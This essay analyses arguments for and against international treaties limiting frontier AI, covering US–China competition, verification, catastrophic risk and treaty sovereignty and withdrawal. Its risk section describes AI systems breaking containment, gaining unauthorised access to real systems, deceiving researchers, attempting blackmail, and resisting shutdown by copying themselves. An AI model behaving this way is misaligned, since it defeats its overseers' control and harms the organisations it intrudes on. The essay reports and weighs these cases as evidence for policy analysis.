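Some people expect a small lead in AI to grow. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin rejects the story that the first country to build AGI has it improve itself, soon gets superintelligence and then "rules the world". AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* also doubts that either country will get far enough ahead to dominate the other, because that would take a breakthrough that the leader could keep to itself.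 If the story is true, even a few months' delay could be decisive. Otherwise, a lag in AI is more like a lag in other military technology, serious but recoverable.

The answer also affects which limits would hurt competitiveness. Beall (2025) told a US House committee that the country is in two races with China, one for an economic, military and geopolitical edge and another to build superintelligence. A limit that stopped only the race to superintelligence could leave most ordinary military and commercial competition alone. Scher and colleagues' cap would restrict that competition too, because developers have already trained commercial models above it.

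### Relative gain

An agreement can make both sides better off and still fail if one of them cares about how much the other gains. A state's relative gain is how much more or less it gains than its rival.

Suppose a cap on AI would be worth 10 points to the United States and 20 to China. Both would escape a shared danger, but China would also benefit because the American lead would stop growing. If the United States considers only its own gain, it should sign. But suppose it also subtracts *k* points for every point by which China gains more than it does. The agreement is then worth 10 − *k*(20 − 10), or 10 − 10*k*, to the United States. If *k* is above 1, the United States would turn down an agreement that benefits it.

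More generally, a state that reasons like this will sign only if its rival's gain is less than (1 + *k*)/*k* times its own. The rival can gain up to twice as much if *k* is 1, but only up to a quarter more if *k* is 4, so in the second case the negotiators would have to divide the benefits almost equally. They would also have to agree on what the benefits were worth, which is hard when nobody knows what the forbidden systems could have done.

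States usually care little whether a friendly trading partner gains more than they do. A richer Canada, for example, is no threat to the United States. They care much more when a rival could turn its advantage into military power. Taken literally, the claim "Whoever wins AI, wins" describes the extreme case, in which only the ranking matters. No agreement could then appeal to both sides, because anything that improved one country's position would worsen the other's.

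James Pethokoukis, who writes about economic policy at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, appeals to this concern with a thought experiment. *Yes, deep concern about China should influence AI policy in Washington* (Pethokoukis, 2026) asks readers to imagine that a Chinese company had unveiled the first powerful language model in late 2022, with American companies one or two years behind. In that world, he writes, Americans have social media while China has "humanity's last invention". Americans might have used the Chinese model and benefited from it, as people elsewhere have from American ones, but many would still have been horrified. The example shows convincingly that people care who is ahead, but not how much of its lead the United States would lose under a particular limit.

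The country that is behind can also worry about relative gains. Under Scher and colleagues' agreement, the United States would give up its lead but keep the best existing models, so Chinese officials could fear that the agreement would keep China in second place. Both governments could reject the same text because each believed it favoured the other.

Some Americans think their country can slow down without giving up its lead. Hal Brands, a foreign policy scholar, argued in AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) that any American slowdown would have to come with serious efforts to make China hold back as well. Amodei, of Anthropic, believes democratic countries can slow down alone only as far as their lead allows. According to Kumari, he wants tighter controls on chip sales, smuggling and remote access to data centres, and expects these could widen the lead over the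 next three to five years. A wider lead would give American companies more time for safety work, but it would also give China less reason to accept an agreement that stopped both countries where they stood.

### Unequal compliance

A limit that is equal on paper might still restrain only one side. An American company that secretly broke it would have to hide this from its employees, its investors, journalists and competitors who would be glad to report it. Many employees of AI companies have already signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, and some might well expose a forbidden project. The government would also have trouble protecting the company, because opponents could sue. Chinese researchers who exposed a project their government wanted to keep secret would run much greater risks, and no independent court or newspaper would take up their case.

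The Dossier post concludes that an agreement to pace AI development "slows down exactly one country: ours". It adds that fear of AI has spread much less in China than in the United States, so Chinese leaders would face less pressure at home to keep their promise.

McBride and Thierer think states in general "cheat and fail to live up to their legal commitments" when their security or prosperity is at stake. That would include the United States, which has its own secret military programmes. The inequality they describe therefore depends more on which states get caught cheating than on which are honest. They argue that nuclear weapons were easier to control because these weapons need rare, expensive or bulky components. To check an AI agreement, inspectors would need detailed access to models, data and private code. McBride and Thierer think governments and companies would refuse it, as some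 companies did when the first government AI safety institutes asked for early access to their models.

They also mention that China declined to sign a non-binding plan for the responsible military use of AI. This is poor evidence that China would cheat. A government that signs agreements it means to break would have had little reason to refuse a non-binding one. The refusal fits better with a government that is careful about what it signs, which would make an agreement harder to reach but possibly easier to keep. A later section addresses the technical question of whether inspectors could detect a secret training run.

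### An authoritarian lead as a catastrophe

Some opponents of a slowdown fear that Chinese leadership in AI would endanger free speech, human rights and open societies around the world, as well as American wealth and power. Vice President JD Vance has said that if the United States paused to work on safety, people could find themselves "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", as the Lawfare article reports. The R Street Institute, the think tank where Thierer works, argues in *Winning the AI Future* that China wants to export its AI along with the censorship and political control built into it.

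This is probably the strongest form of the competitiveness objection, because both sides are warning of a catastrophe. Supporters of limits can reply to a warning about lost profits that survival matters more, but it is harder for them to dismiss a warning that people might live under a government they could never remove, with AI systems watching them and putting down any revolt. Amodei takes the danger from AI very seriously and still thinks democracies must stay ahead of China.

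Chinese values could spread if businesses and governments adopt Chinese models that avoid certain topics or favour Beijing's positions. That would be harmful, but people can modify an open model or switch to a different one. Chinese values could also spread if China became strong enough to dictate terms to other countries, which is much more worrying because it would be far harder to reverse. The doubts raised in AI Frontiers about a dominating lead apply to this second possibility, so the argument from values depends heavily on how large and lasting a lead in AI can be.

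The argument also assumes that whoever builds superintelligence will control it. The Persuasion essay denies this, describing such systems as agents that would pursue their own objectives whoever built them. If that is right, it makes little difference whether the builder is a democracy. An American victory also might not protect freedom. According to Kumari, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has named two major dangers from AI: losing control of it, and too much power ending up with one person or company. The second could happen in a democracy too.

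### Acting alone, acting together and cheating

The competitiveness objection combines three claims that could be true or false independently: that a country that limits AI alone will lose ground, that a limit would be costly even if every major power complied with it, and that some powers would not comply.

Raus moves quickly from saying there is little chance that China would respect an international ban to saying that a domestic ban would tie America's hands. His main targets are proposals by Senator Bernie Sanders and the British MP Alex Sobel for national bans on superintelligence. The disadvantage of acting alone is a reasonable objection to those proposals, but not to a treaty that takes effect only when both the United States and China have joined. Many supporters of limits share his worry about acting alone. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, writes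 in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* that an American ban on new data centres would be "unilateral disarmament". It wants a global ban based on conditional agreements, so that no country has to restrict itself alone.

Each claim calls for different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| A country that limits AI alone loses ground | Firms, investors and researchers leave after one country tightens its rules | A country slows down for less time than its lead lasts and stays ahead |
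| A limit that every major power keeps is still costly | Most of the benefits come from models above the limit | Most of the benefits come from wider use of models below it |
| Some powers would break a mutual limit | States broke similar treaties and gained from it before anyone noticed | Other states can detect large training runs early enough to respond |

The losses from a mutual limit have little to do with China. ITIF's *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025), from a Washington technology think tank, says that a ban would halt scientific progress and credits today's AI with advances in medicine and materials science. Patients would miss out on treatments that AI could have helped discover, whether or not Chinese patients missed out too. In *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement* (2026), Pethokoukis attributes calls for a permanent ban to a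 dislike of the risk and disruption of economic dynamism. These are objections to giving up progress, and they would apply even in a world with only one country. Competition matters here only if one side loses more than the other, as the leader might.

Forecasts of these losses differ enormously. AI 2040, a scenario that follows AI 2027, favours an American-Chinese deal that delays superintelligence until 2040. It describes "controlled explosive growth", with the economy growing by 50% in 2032 and by an average of 100% a year through 2037, while employment falls to 12%. If AI could bring anything like that growth without superintelligence, the economic losses from a mutual limit would be very small by ordinary standards. Pethokoukis, in the newsletter issue *FP! Week In Review #41*, rejects the scenario mainly because he finds its economics absurd.

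The Dossier post treats a mutual agreement as unilateral disarmament because it assumes that China would cheat. If China did, and the United States kept its word, the United States would be acting alone, but only until it found out and could start training again. Its loss would be whatever China had gained in the meantime, plus the time American companies needed to restart. A lag of a few months might be tolerable if AI improves gradually, but disastrous if the first country to reach some level of capability can stop everyone else.

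Amodei's conditions for a deal with authoritarian governments reflect this. According to Kumari, he thinks an agreement must either have strong verification or be narrow enough that cheating would not give either side an existential military advantage. The easiest step on his list is a ban on certain dangerous uses. Harder ones include joint testing for acute risks, a global standards body, and perhaps a limit on how fast AI systems may improve themselves. He considers a broad agreement to slow AI development much harder still, because the incentive to cheat could be enormous.

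## The case that a shared catastrophic risk justifies limits

The competitiveness objection treats AI as a race that one country wins at the expense of the others. Supporters of limits think every country could lose. Their argument runs as follows:

1. People might lose control of advanced AI.
2. The harm would reach every state, whoever built the system.
3. Competition leaves developers less time to make AI safe.
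4. No state can remove the danger by itself.
5. States therefore have reason to accept limits that bind their rivals as well as themselves.

The argument gives states a reason to accept limits, but the drawbacks of limits could still outweigh it. A later section compares the two. The argument also does not specify what the limits should be, and some scholars who accept its premises doubt that a cap on AI capabilities could last.

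### How people could lose control

Developers shape a model's goals indirectly, through training. In reinforcement learning, one of the main training methods, they reward behaviour that looks like what they want, and the model changes in ways that earn it more reward. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes two ways this can go wrong. The reward may not match what people want, so that a capable system finds an unintended way to earn it. Or the system may behave well in training for reasons nobody can see, then behave differently when people use it for something new. Tests may not reveal the problem, because frontier models can often detect that they are being tested and sometimes adjust their behaviour.

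A system with the wrong goals could be dangerous without being hostile. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, and a system can't pursue its goal once it is switched off. A very capable system might therefore gather resources that people need and resist attempts to stop it. Rendall and colleagues don't think people could simply switch off a superintelligence, since it could copy itself across the internet or persuade someone to leave it running.

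They don't claim that any of this is certain. They quote Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI systems pose a large existential risk or that they pose none.

### The incidents of 2026

Until the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, most evidence for this danger came from theory and laboratory experiments. Some 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, took part in the break-in to solve a problem, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, the researchers running OpenAI's test did not know about the break-in at the time, and hundreds of agents had coordinated to reach the open internet. In September, Anthropic said its Claude models had gained unauthorised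 access to other organisations' real systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests.

Rendall and colleagues cite the reports on the OpenAI break-in as evidence that AI systems will knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, the first of two failures they describe. This failure happened to a leading developer that was trying to contain its agents.

Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* describes other Anthropic experiments, in which models deceived researchers or tried blackmail in simulated settings. It cautions that controlled tests like these do not show that today's AI can escape into the real world. The break-ins are stronger evidence on that point because the agents entered real companies' systems.

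The break-ins are still very weak evidence about the risk of extinction. The agents were working on tasks people had given them, and Anthropic's tests were about hacking. An agent that ignores a boundary while doing its task may have no lasting goals of its own. It may not resist being shut down, and it could not keep itself running without the people who supply its electricity and chips. We can also infer little from four incidents about how often agents behave this way unless we know how many tests Anthropic ran.

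The incidents matter more as evidence about developers. OpenAI's containment failed, and its researchers found out only afterwards. A company can apologise for and repair the damage done by today's agents, but if superintelligence is possible, the same mistake with a superintelligent system might be impossible to correct.

### What experts estimate

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He called this his personal view and later said that the risk from currently available models was low. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped create modern AI, told the BBC that 10% did not seem unreasonable. He also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", as International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reported.

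*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates of catastrophic risk from AI that range from below 0.01%, for the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for Roman Yampolskiy, who studies AI safety. Some of the people listed were estimating the chance of human extinction, and others the chance that humanity would permanently lose power, which it could survive.

Surveys cover more than a few famous people. Advocates of limits often cite AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), conducted in October 2023 with 2,778 AI researchers. One question asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered it gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean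 is much higher because a minority gave very high estimates.

Estimates of the risk depend on how the question is worded and who is asked. Between 38% and 51% of survey respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Scher and colleagues cite the 38%, which came from a question that assumed AI would eventually outperform humans at every task. Before a public event at Harvard, the organisers put a similar question to their audience, and the mean estimate was 50.5%. The organisers suggest several reasons for the difference, including changed wording, more than two years of AI progress and an audience that had chosen to attend an event about this danger.

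Two newer surveys asked about concerns rather than probabilities. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose, from a list of 24, the three AI risks that worried them most for 2025–2030. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice, picked by 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power at 23.5%. Even the top concern was chosen only about twice as often as it would have been at random (12.5%). The five-year horizon probably favoured dangers that people can already see.

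The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, after the summer's incidents. It asked whether an AI system able to improve itself could be a major risk to humanity within five years. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, 30.4% found this very plausible, 33.3% somewhat plausible and 7.8% not at all plausible. Almost 40% wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow. But nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and most thought the major risks came from how people use AI and from its effects on society. The poll was small, and someone can call a risk "plausible" while thinking it very unlikely.

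These figures make it hard to dismiss the danger as a fringe concern, but they are much less useful as measurements, because nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction. With a weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain, we can check how often it rained after similar forecasts.

### Doubts about the danger

James Fearon, a political scientist, asks how anyone can usefully define superintelligence if we assume that we can't yet conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues reply that something can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They point out that people could not have imagined viruses before modern medicine, yet biological warfare has since become a real risk. This reply works if Fearon means that the danger must be small, but it gives no reason to think that the danger is large. Treaty drafters also face the problem of defining superintelligence, which is partly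 why the draft treaties use compute thresholds instead.

Another doubt is about how fast AI will improve. Many warnings assume an "intelligence explosion" in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design still better ones, and that it will be over before governments can react. Rendall and colleagues list David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* among what may be the strongest arguments against this idea. The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and the researcher Tom Davidson have published a reply.

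Much of this disagreement depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Suppose that each generation of AI doubles the speed of research and that the first takes a year to build. If every generation needs the same amount of research, the second takes six months, the third takes three, and progress accelerates without limit within two years. If each generation needs twice as much research as the last, every one takes a year and progress stays steady. If each needs three times as much, progress slows down. Nobody knows which case is most realistic. Slower progress would not make AI safe, but it would give governments more time to see problems and agree on a response, so they would have less reason to impose strict limits in advance.

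Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that the predictions are not falsifiable. Scientific claims have to be open to proof or disproof, she told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. Hubinger's estimate is hard to disprove, because even someone who put the chance of extinction at 10% would expect everyone to still be alive in 2036. Governments also plan for nuclear war without being able to test how likely it is, but they know what nuclear weapons do, whereas the systems that Hubinger fears don't exist yet. The best way to answer Khlaaf's objection is to test the smaller claims on which the prediction rests, such as whether agents stay within the limits that developers set.

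Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor who also has a doctorate in microbiology, doubts that an AI system could turn a design for a deadly virus into a real one. He told Scripps News that every step has to happen in the right order and under the right conditions, and that one mistake ruins the process. Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, answers that a superintelligent system could trick a person into doing the work. That person would face the same difficulties in the laboratory, though with expert help. Xing's argument is a reason to think extinction by virus is less likely. It has less bearing on whether people could permanently lose control of weapons, money or infrastructure, much of which already runs on computers.

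Together, these doubts lower the estimated probability of a catastrophe but do not rule one out. The premise that people might lose control requires only that the chance be large enough to matter, and both the theory and the 2026 incidents give it some support.

### Why the harm would be shared

Miotti argues in Persuasion that superintelligent systems would pursue their own objectives, so no country has an interest in anyone, "including itself", building one. An American-built system outside American control would endanger the United States as much as China.

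Some Chinese commentators agree, at least in general terms. In the state-run Global Times article *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Chen (2026) reported that declaring a winner of the AI race would not make shared AI risks disappear. But Xin Qiang of Fudan University told the newspaper that AI governance must not lock in existing technological advantages or hold back other countries' development. Ma Jihua, an industry analyst, said the United States would not constrain China's progress. Chinese officials could therefore accept that the danger is shared and still reject a cap they thought was unfair.

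The claim that everyone would be harmed is convincing for extinction, but much less so for smaller disasters. If an AI system got out of control and shut down one country's electricity for a month, that country would suffer most of the harm, and a rival might even benefit. A government that expects accidents of this size has good reason to want safeguards at home, but little reason to give up anything to protect its rival.

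### What racing does to safety

Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers of a race to superintelligence: a rival might win, the race might start a war, or humanity might lose control of the superintelligence. The first alone should worry an American who favours racing, since at most one country can win and it might not be the United States.

An AI race could lead to war in several ways. Faster weapons leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, so a government that was falling behind might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system, which automated part of the launch decision, is a precedent. AI capabilities are harder to count than missiles or planes, so both sides could enter a war expecting to win. A government that thought its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might also attack first. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United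 States or China would attack a nuclear-armed rival over a technology that many politicians still regard as science fiction, but they think this could change if one country's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

Racing makes a loss of control more likely because safety research takes time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that if racing doubles the speed of AI development, researchers have only half as long to study and use each generation of models before a stronger one replaces it. Researchers would therefore know less about safety by the time models reached any given level of capability. Companies in a race would also assign more of their staff and computing power to making models stronger.

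They also argue that a race would make safety research less valuable, even if nobody cut its funding. In a model they take from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, development is safe as long as AI's capabilities stay below the level developers know how to handle. Much of today's safety research consists of tests that can show a company it is about to cross that line, but the warning is useless if competition keeps the company from stopping.

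People inside the companies report this pressure. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which company employees signed, says that companies and countries alike face "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. It asks for the tools to make a slowdown possible, not an immediate slowdown. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after also working at OpenAI, said that Anthropic understood the stakes but was "locked in a race to get there first". His complaint was about two American companies, and an American law could relieve the pressure between them without a treaty, as long as foreign companies were far enough behind.

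Some people think racing could make AI safer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that researchers may need more capable models to learn how to control them, so slowing AI development could also slow safety research. They reply that much of the necessary work is political and social, such as writing laws, easing tensions between China and the United States, and keeping dangerous people away from powerful systems. This work takes time, and better models cannot speed it up much.

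In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an argument similar to Amodei's, that a large enough lead would let the United States slow down near the end of the race to get safety right. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan requires China to let the United States win and the American government to use its lead for safety. They think the Trump administration has shown little interest in doing so. But that criticism applies to this administration more than to the plan, since a president who cared more about loss of control might use the lead as Aschenbrenner hoped.

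The United States and China may not be in a full race yet. Rendall and colleagues point out that neither has adopted the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, that China does not obviously talk or behave as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first, and that the US had repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports. The US tightened those controls in November, a month after their paper appeared. Rendall and colleagues fear that American talk of a race could persuade China to start one.

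### Why one state cannot remove the danger

If several states can build a dangerous system, everyone's safety depends on the least careful of them. Rendall and colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse". A 2020 study they cite found 72 projects in 37 countries aiming at AGI, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Probably few of those projects could afford frontier training runs today. But the United States could ban superintelligence at home and still be harmed if a Chinese company built it, and a Chinese ban would have the same weakness. Scher and colleagues conclude that avoiding extinction would require coordination among all the relevant companies and governments.

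A single state can still do a lot. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so a country that found a way to keep such systems under control would have good reason to share it. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think AI safety research could spread the same way, without a treaty.

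This is a serious challenge to the case for binding limits, because it suggests that developers could share a safety solution instead of agreeing to limits. But the challenge depends on somebody finding a solution in time and on other developers being willing to use it. A company might ignore a safety method that made its models slower or more expensive. The challenge also applies only to accidents. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that even a perfect method for making AI do what its owners intend would leave other catastrophes possible.

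### Different dangers call for different limits

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count an event as catastrophic if it kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad in some other way. They list five such risks:

- AI systems with the wrong goals take power.
- A person or group uses an obedient AI system to seize power.
- A state starts a war to stop its rival from building advanced AI.
- Rapid disruptions weaken society until it collapses.
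- People hand over more and more decisions to AI, each for sensible reasons, until nobody is in charge.

Solving the technical problem of control would remove only the danger of AI systems with the wrong goals. It might make misuse more dangerous, because an AI system that reliably obeys its owner is a better tool for a dictator.

If the risk is losing control of an AI system, limits have to apply before or during development, because people may be unable to correct the system once it exists. Such limits could include a cap on training or a requirement to pass safety tests before building a stronger model. Opponents who cite sovereignty and competitiveness dislike these limits most.

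Preventing misuse calls for rules on who can use a model and how well its owner must protect it from theft. A cap on future training would do little to stop a terrorist who already had a dangerous model. Open models make it harder to keep dangerous capabilities away from criminals, so an agreement against misuse might have to restrict them, even though they reduce inequality between states.

To prevent war, governments could keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, set up emergency communication channels and tell each other enough about their projects to avoid panic. The understandings that Trump and Xi reached in late 2026 are closest to these measures. Such measures could reduce the risk of war considerably without making superintelligence any easier to control, and a government could support them while rejecting every limit on development.

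None of these limits would do much to stop people from gradually handing decisions to existing AI systems. To prevent that, governments would need rules that keep people responsible for important decisions, and each country could adopt many of these rules on its own.

### Alternatives to racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider two alternatives to racing: deterrence and cooperation. They discuss a form of deterrence in which states would threaten to sabotage or even bomb any project that came close to superintelligence, but they are unsure whether this is wise. It could buy time, but a government that misread a rival's project might start a nuclear war. Deterrence would also get harder as better algorithms reduced the need for large data centres.

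They prefer cooperation because it can address the same fear of a rival's dominance without threatening an attack. States could agree not to build AGI for now, agree on compulsory safety tests and monitoring without capping capabilities, or just do safety research together. Each of these steps could help without the others. Even two governments that rejected every limit on development could study together how to prevent misuse. A later section examines the game models behind their claim that racing is in nobody's interest.

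Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful that caps would last, because they think better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, whatever a treaty forbids. They would therefore put more effort into steering AI development towards safer forms and into joint safety research, starting by bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums. Scher and colleagues would answer that doubt with their proposed ban on some AI research. Even a cap that failed after ten years would help if safety researchers used the time well.

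Some states may be tempted to break any agreement they reach. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think penalties would have to be very strong, and perhaps apply even to quite small violations, because the first country to build AGI might gain so much from cheating. They admit that few concrete proposals for such penalties exist, and offer severe economic sanctions as an example.

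## Whether accepting limits by treaty infringes sovereignty

No country would be legally required to join an agreement limiting AI, so supporters of limits answer the sovereignty objection by arguing that a government exercises its sovereignty when it signs a treaty. This argument works well for governments that join, less well for their voters, and not at all for states that refuse to sign.

### What a state gives up by signing

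The classic authority for the reply is the *Case of the S.S. "Wimbledon"* (1923), decided by the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's International Court of Justice. In March 1921 the *Wimbledon*, an English steamship chartered by a French company, was carrying 4,200 tons of munitions and artillery stores to the Polish naval base at Danzig. Germany was neutral in the war between Poland and Russia and had banned arms shipments to both, so the director of traffic on Germany's Kiel Canal turned the ship away. But Germany had promised in the Treaty of Versailles to keep the canal open to the ships of every country at peace with it, and Britain, France, Italy and Japan sued.

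Germany argued that its rights as a neutral were an essential part of its sovereignty, which it could not renounce in advance. The court disagreed. It accepted that the treaty put "an important limitation" on how Germany could use its sovereign rights over the canal, but held that no promise to act or refrain from acting abandons sovereignty, because the right to make such promises is itself "an attribute of State sovereignty". It also mentioned the Suez and Panama canals, where states had accepted restrictions meant to be permanent.

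By this reasoning, a United States that promised never to train a model above 10^24 FLOP would be as sovereign in law as before. The judgment also offers some protection against vague terms, because the court thought judges should read a doubtful clause that limits sovereignty narrowly, as long as they don't defeat its plain meaning. Schücking (1923), the German judge, dissented and wanted an even narrower reading. But this protection depends on having a court, and under Scher and colleagues' draft, disputes would go to the Executive Council, which also sets policy.

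The case is also an awkward example of free consent, because Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles after losing a war, under the threat of renewed fighting. Modern law voids a treaty signed under an unlawful threat of force, but it doesn't clearly extend this rule to economic pressure. A small country's consent to an AI treaty could therefore be valid even if it agreed only because the United States and China had threatened its trade.

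### Who decides after the signature

Germany accepted a fixed rule about one canal, but a state that joined Scher and colleagues' agreement would also accept a procedure for changing the rules. Kratsios's argument for self-government is stronger against that procedure than against the original promise.

Scher and colleagues would require the Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, to act by consensus. In an emergency, the head of its technical body could immediately change the compute thresholds or which research is forbidden, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval. American voters could not remove the council, but they could replace the government that represents them on it, whose agreement any lasting change would need. For Americans, this addresses much of the concern about a remote international body.

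Two problems remain for them. First, the veto would belong to the country's representative on the council, presumably an official who answers to the president. The Senate might approve the original treaty and then have no vote when a president and China agreed to tighten the cap. Second, any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. A Chinese official could stop an American company from training a fairly small model in Texas, unless the technical body had exempted that kind of work. The United States would have the same power in China, which makes the arrangement fair between the two governments but doesn't give voters in Texas control over the decision.

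Other countries would have much less control. The council could amend the agreement for every party by its own consensus. A country such as Brazil could recommend changes, which the council would have to consider but could reject. Once Brazil had joined, two foreign governments could rewrite its obligations without its further consent. The wider council in the *If Anyone Builds It* draft would reduce this problem, although most countries would still have no seat at any given time.

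States have accepted unusual outside control when they were frightened enough. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) points out that states had never voluntarily given an international body as much control as they gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit nuclear sites. Finke attributes this to their strong belief that nuclear war was an unacceptable danger. Governments that believed the same about AI might accept similar control, but Kratsios and Trump currently don't.

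### Leaving

Voters can recover a power they have delegated if their government can leave the treaty. Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party withdraw if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must give three months' notice (not six, as Finke states).

Only North Korea has used Article X. It gave notice in 1993 but reversed the decision before the notice period ended. In 2003 it announced its withdrawal, citing hostile American policy and an IAEA resolution, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon. Many parties don't recognise the withdrawal, and the United States considers North Korea in violation of the treaty. Scher and colleagues admit that the resulting sanctions did not stop the weapons programme.

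Breakout, a sudden return to forbidden development, could be much faster with AI than with nuclear weapons. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon more than three years after withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Suppose a state left an AI agreement with 100,000 H100 chips that it had been using lawfully to run existing models. At 40% of their rated speed, these chips would pass the cap of 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours and reach 10^26, a hundred times the cap, in a month. The state would need time to prepare its data and code, but it could do much of that during the notice period.

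The two AI proposals deal with this danger very differently.

| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Finke | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 3 months | 4 months | 12 months |
| What a leaving state must give up | Nothing specified | Nothing specified | All large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment |
| Duration | 25 years at first, extended indefinitely in 1995 | 5 years, then agreed conditions, a 2-year extension or an end | Unlimited |

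Finke worries most about a state outside the agreement getting enough chips to catch up. The parties would need to leave in time to stay ahead of it. Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. This notice period is shorter than those in nearly three-quarters of the 86 international agreements in a study Finke cites. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would not include a withdrawal clause.

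Scher and colleagues worry more about a state that leaves the treaty. Their draft would let a state withdraw "in exercising its national sovereignty", wording close to Article X. But during the year's notice, the state would have to move its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment abroad, to recipients the council approved, or make them permanently unusable. If it later worked towards superintelligence, the remaining parties could sabotage or attack the project. Scher and colleagues also mention stronger measures that they leave out of the draft, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters.

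Under Finke's terms, a newly elected American government could take the country back to roughly where it stood before the treaty. Under Scher and colleagues' terms, it would have the legal right to leave, but hardly any government would use it, because leaving would mean dismantling nearly every serious AI data centre in the country, including those that hospitals and banks had come to rely on. Finke's terms let the country keep its chips, which makes exit meaningful for voters but also makes a breakout quick. A longer notice period would give other states more time to respond, but voters would also have to wait longer for the exit to take effect.

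A state can sometimes leave a treaty that has no exit clause. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties generally allows this only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances can also be grounds for leaving, under strict conditions. Finke finds it hard to predict which changes would qualify, but thinks one likely example is an outsider gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the parties.

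### Ending the limits on purpose

A government might accept a strict limit more readily if it knew when the limit would end. Finke reviewed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, but found none that states a specific condition under which it would end. Their exit terms mainly cover states that want to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

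Finke proposes raising a compute cap in steps. The parties would agree on conditions that show AI development has become safer, and the cap would rise each time they met one. For example, it could start at 10^24 FLOP and rise tenfold three times, to 10^27. A high enough cap would have the same effect as ending the agreement.

The conditions for relaxing the cap are hard to write. One option is to require a model that testers can't trick into giving harmful answers. In a test that Finke describes, people spent about 3,000 hours attacking a model, and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Another option is to relax the cap after a period without serious AI incidents, but someone who wanted to keep it could cause an incident deliberately, and a good record with weak models proves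 little about stronger ones. The parties could also ask a council of experts to decide. Governments might see the council as a limit on their sovereignty, especially if it was more cautious than they were.

Finke would therefore postpone the choice. The cap would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering AI systems that act against human intentions, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would have to agree to these conditions. If they failed to, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

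This gives a lot of power to whichever party wants the limits to end, because it can reject every proposal and wait. Scher and colleagues' draft instead continues indefinitely and can be relaxed only by consensus on the council, so either the United States or China could keep the cap in place after the other had decided it was no longer needed. Finke's version protects a state from being bound by a limit it no longer supports, but a state that gave up its lead for five years might get little lasting safety in return.

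### Harm across borders

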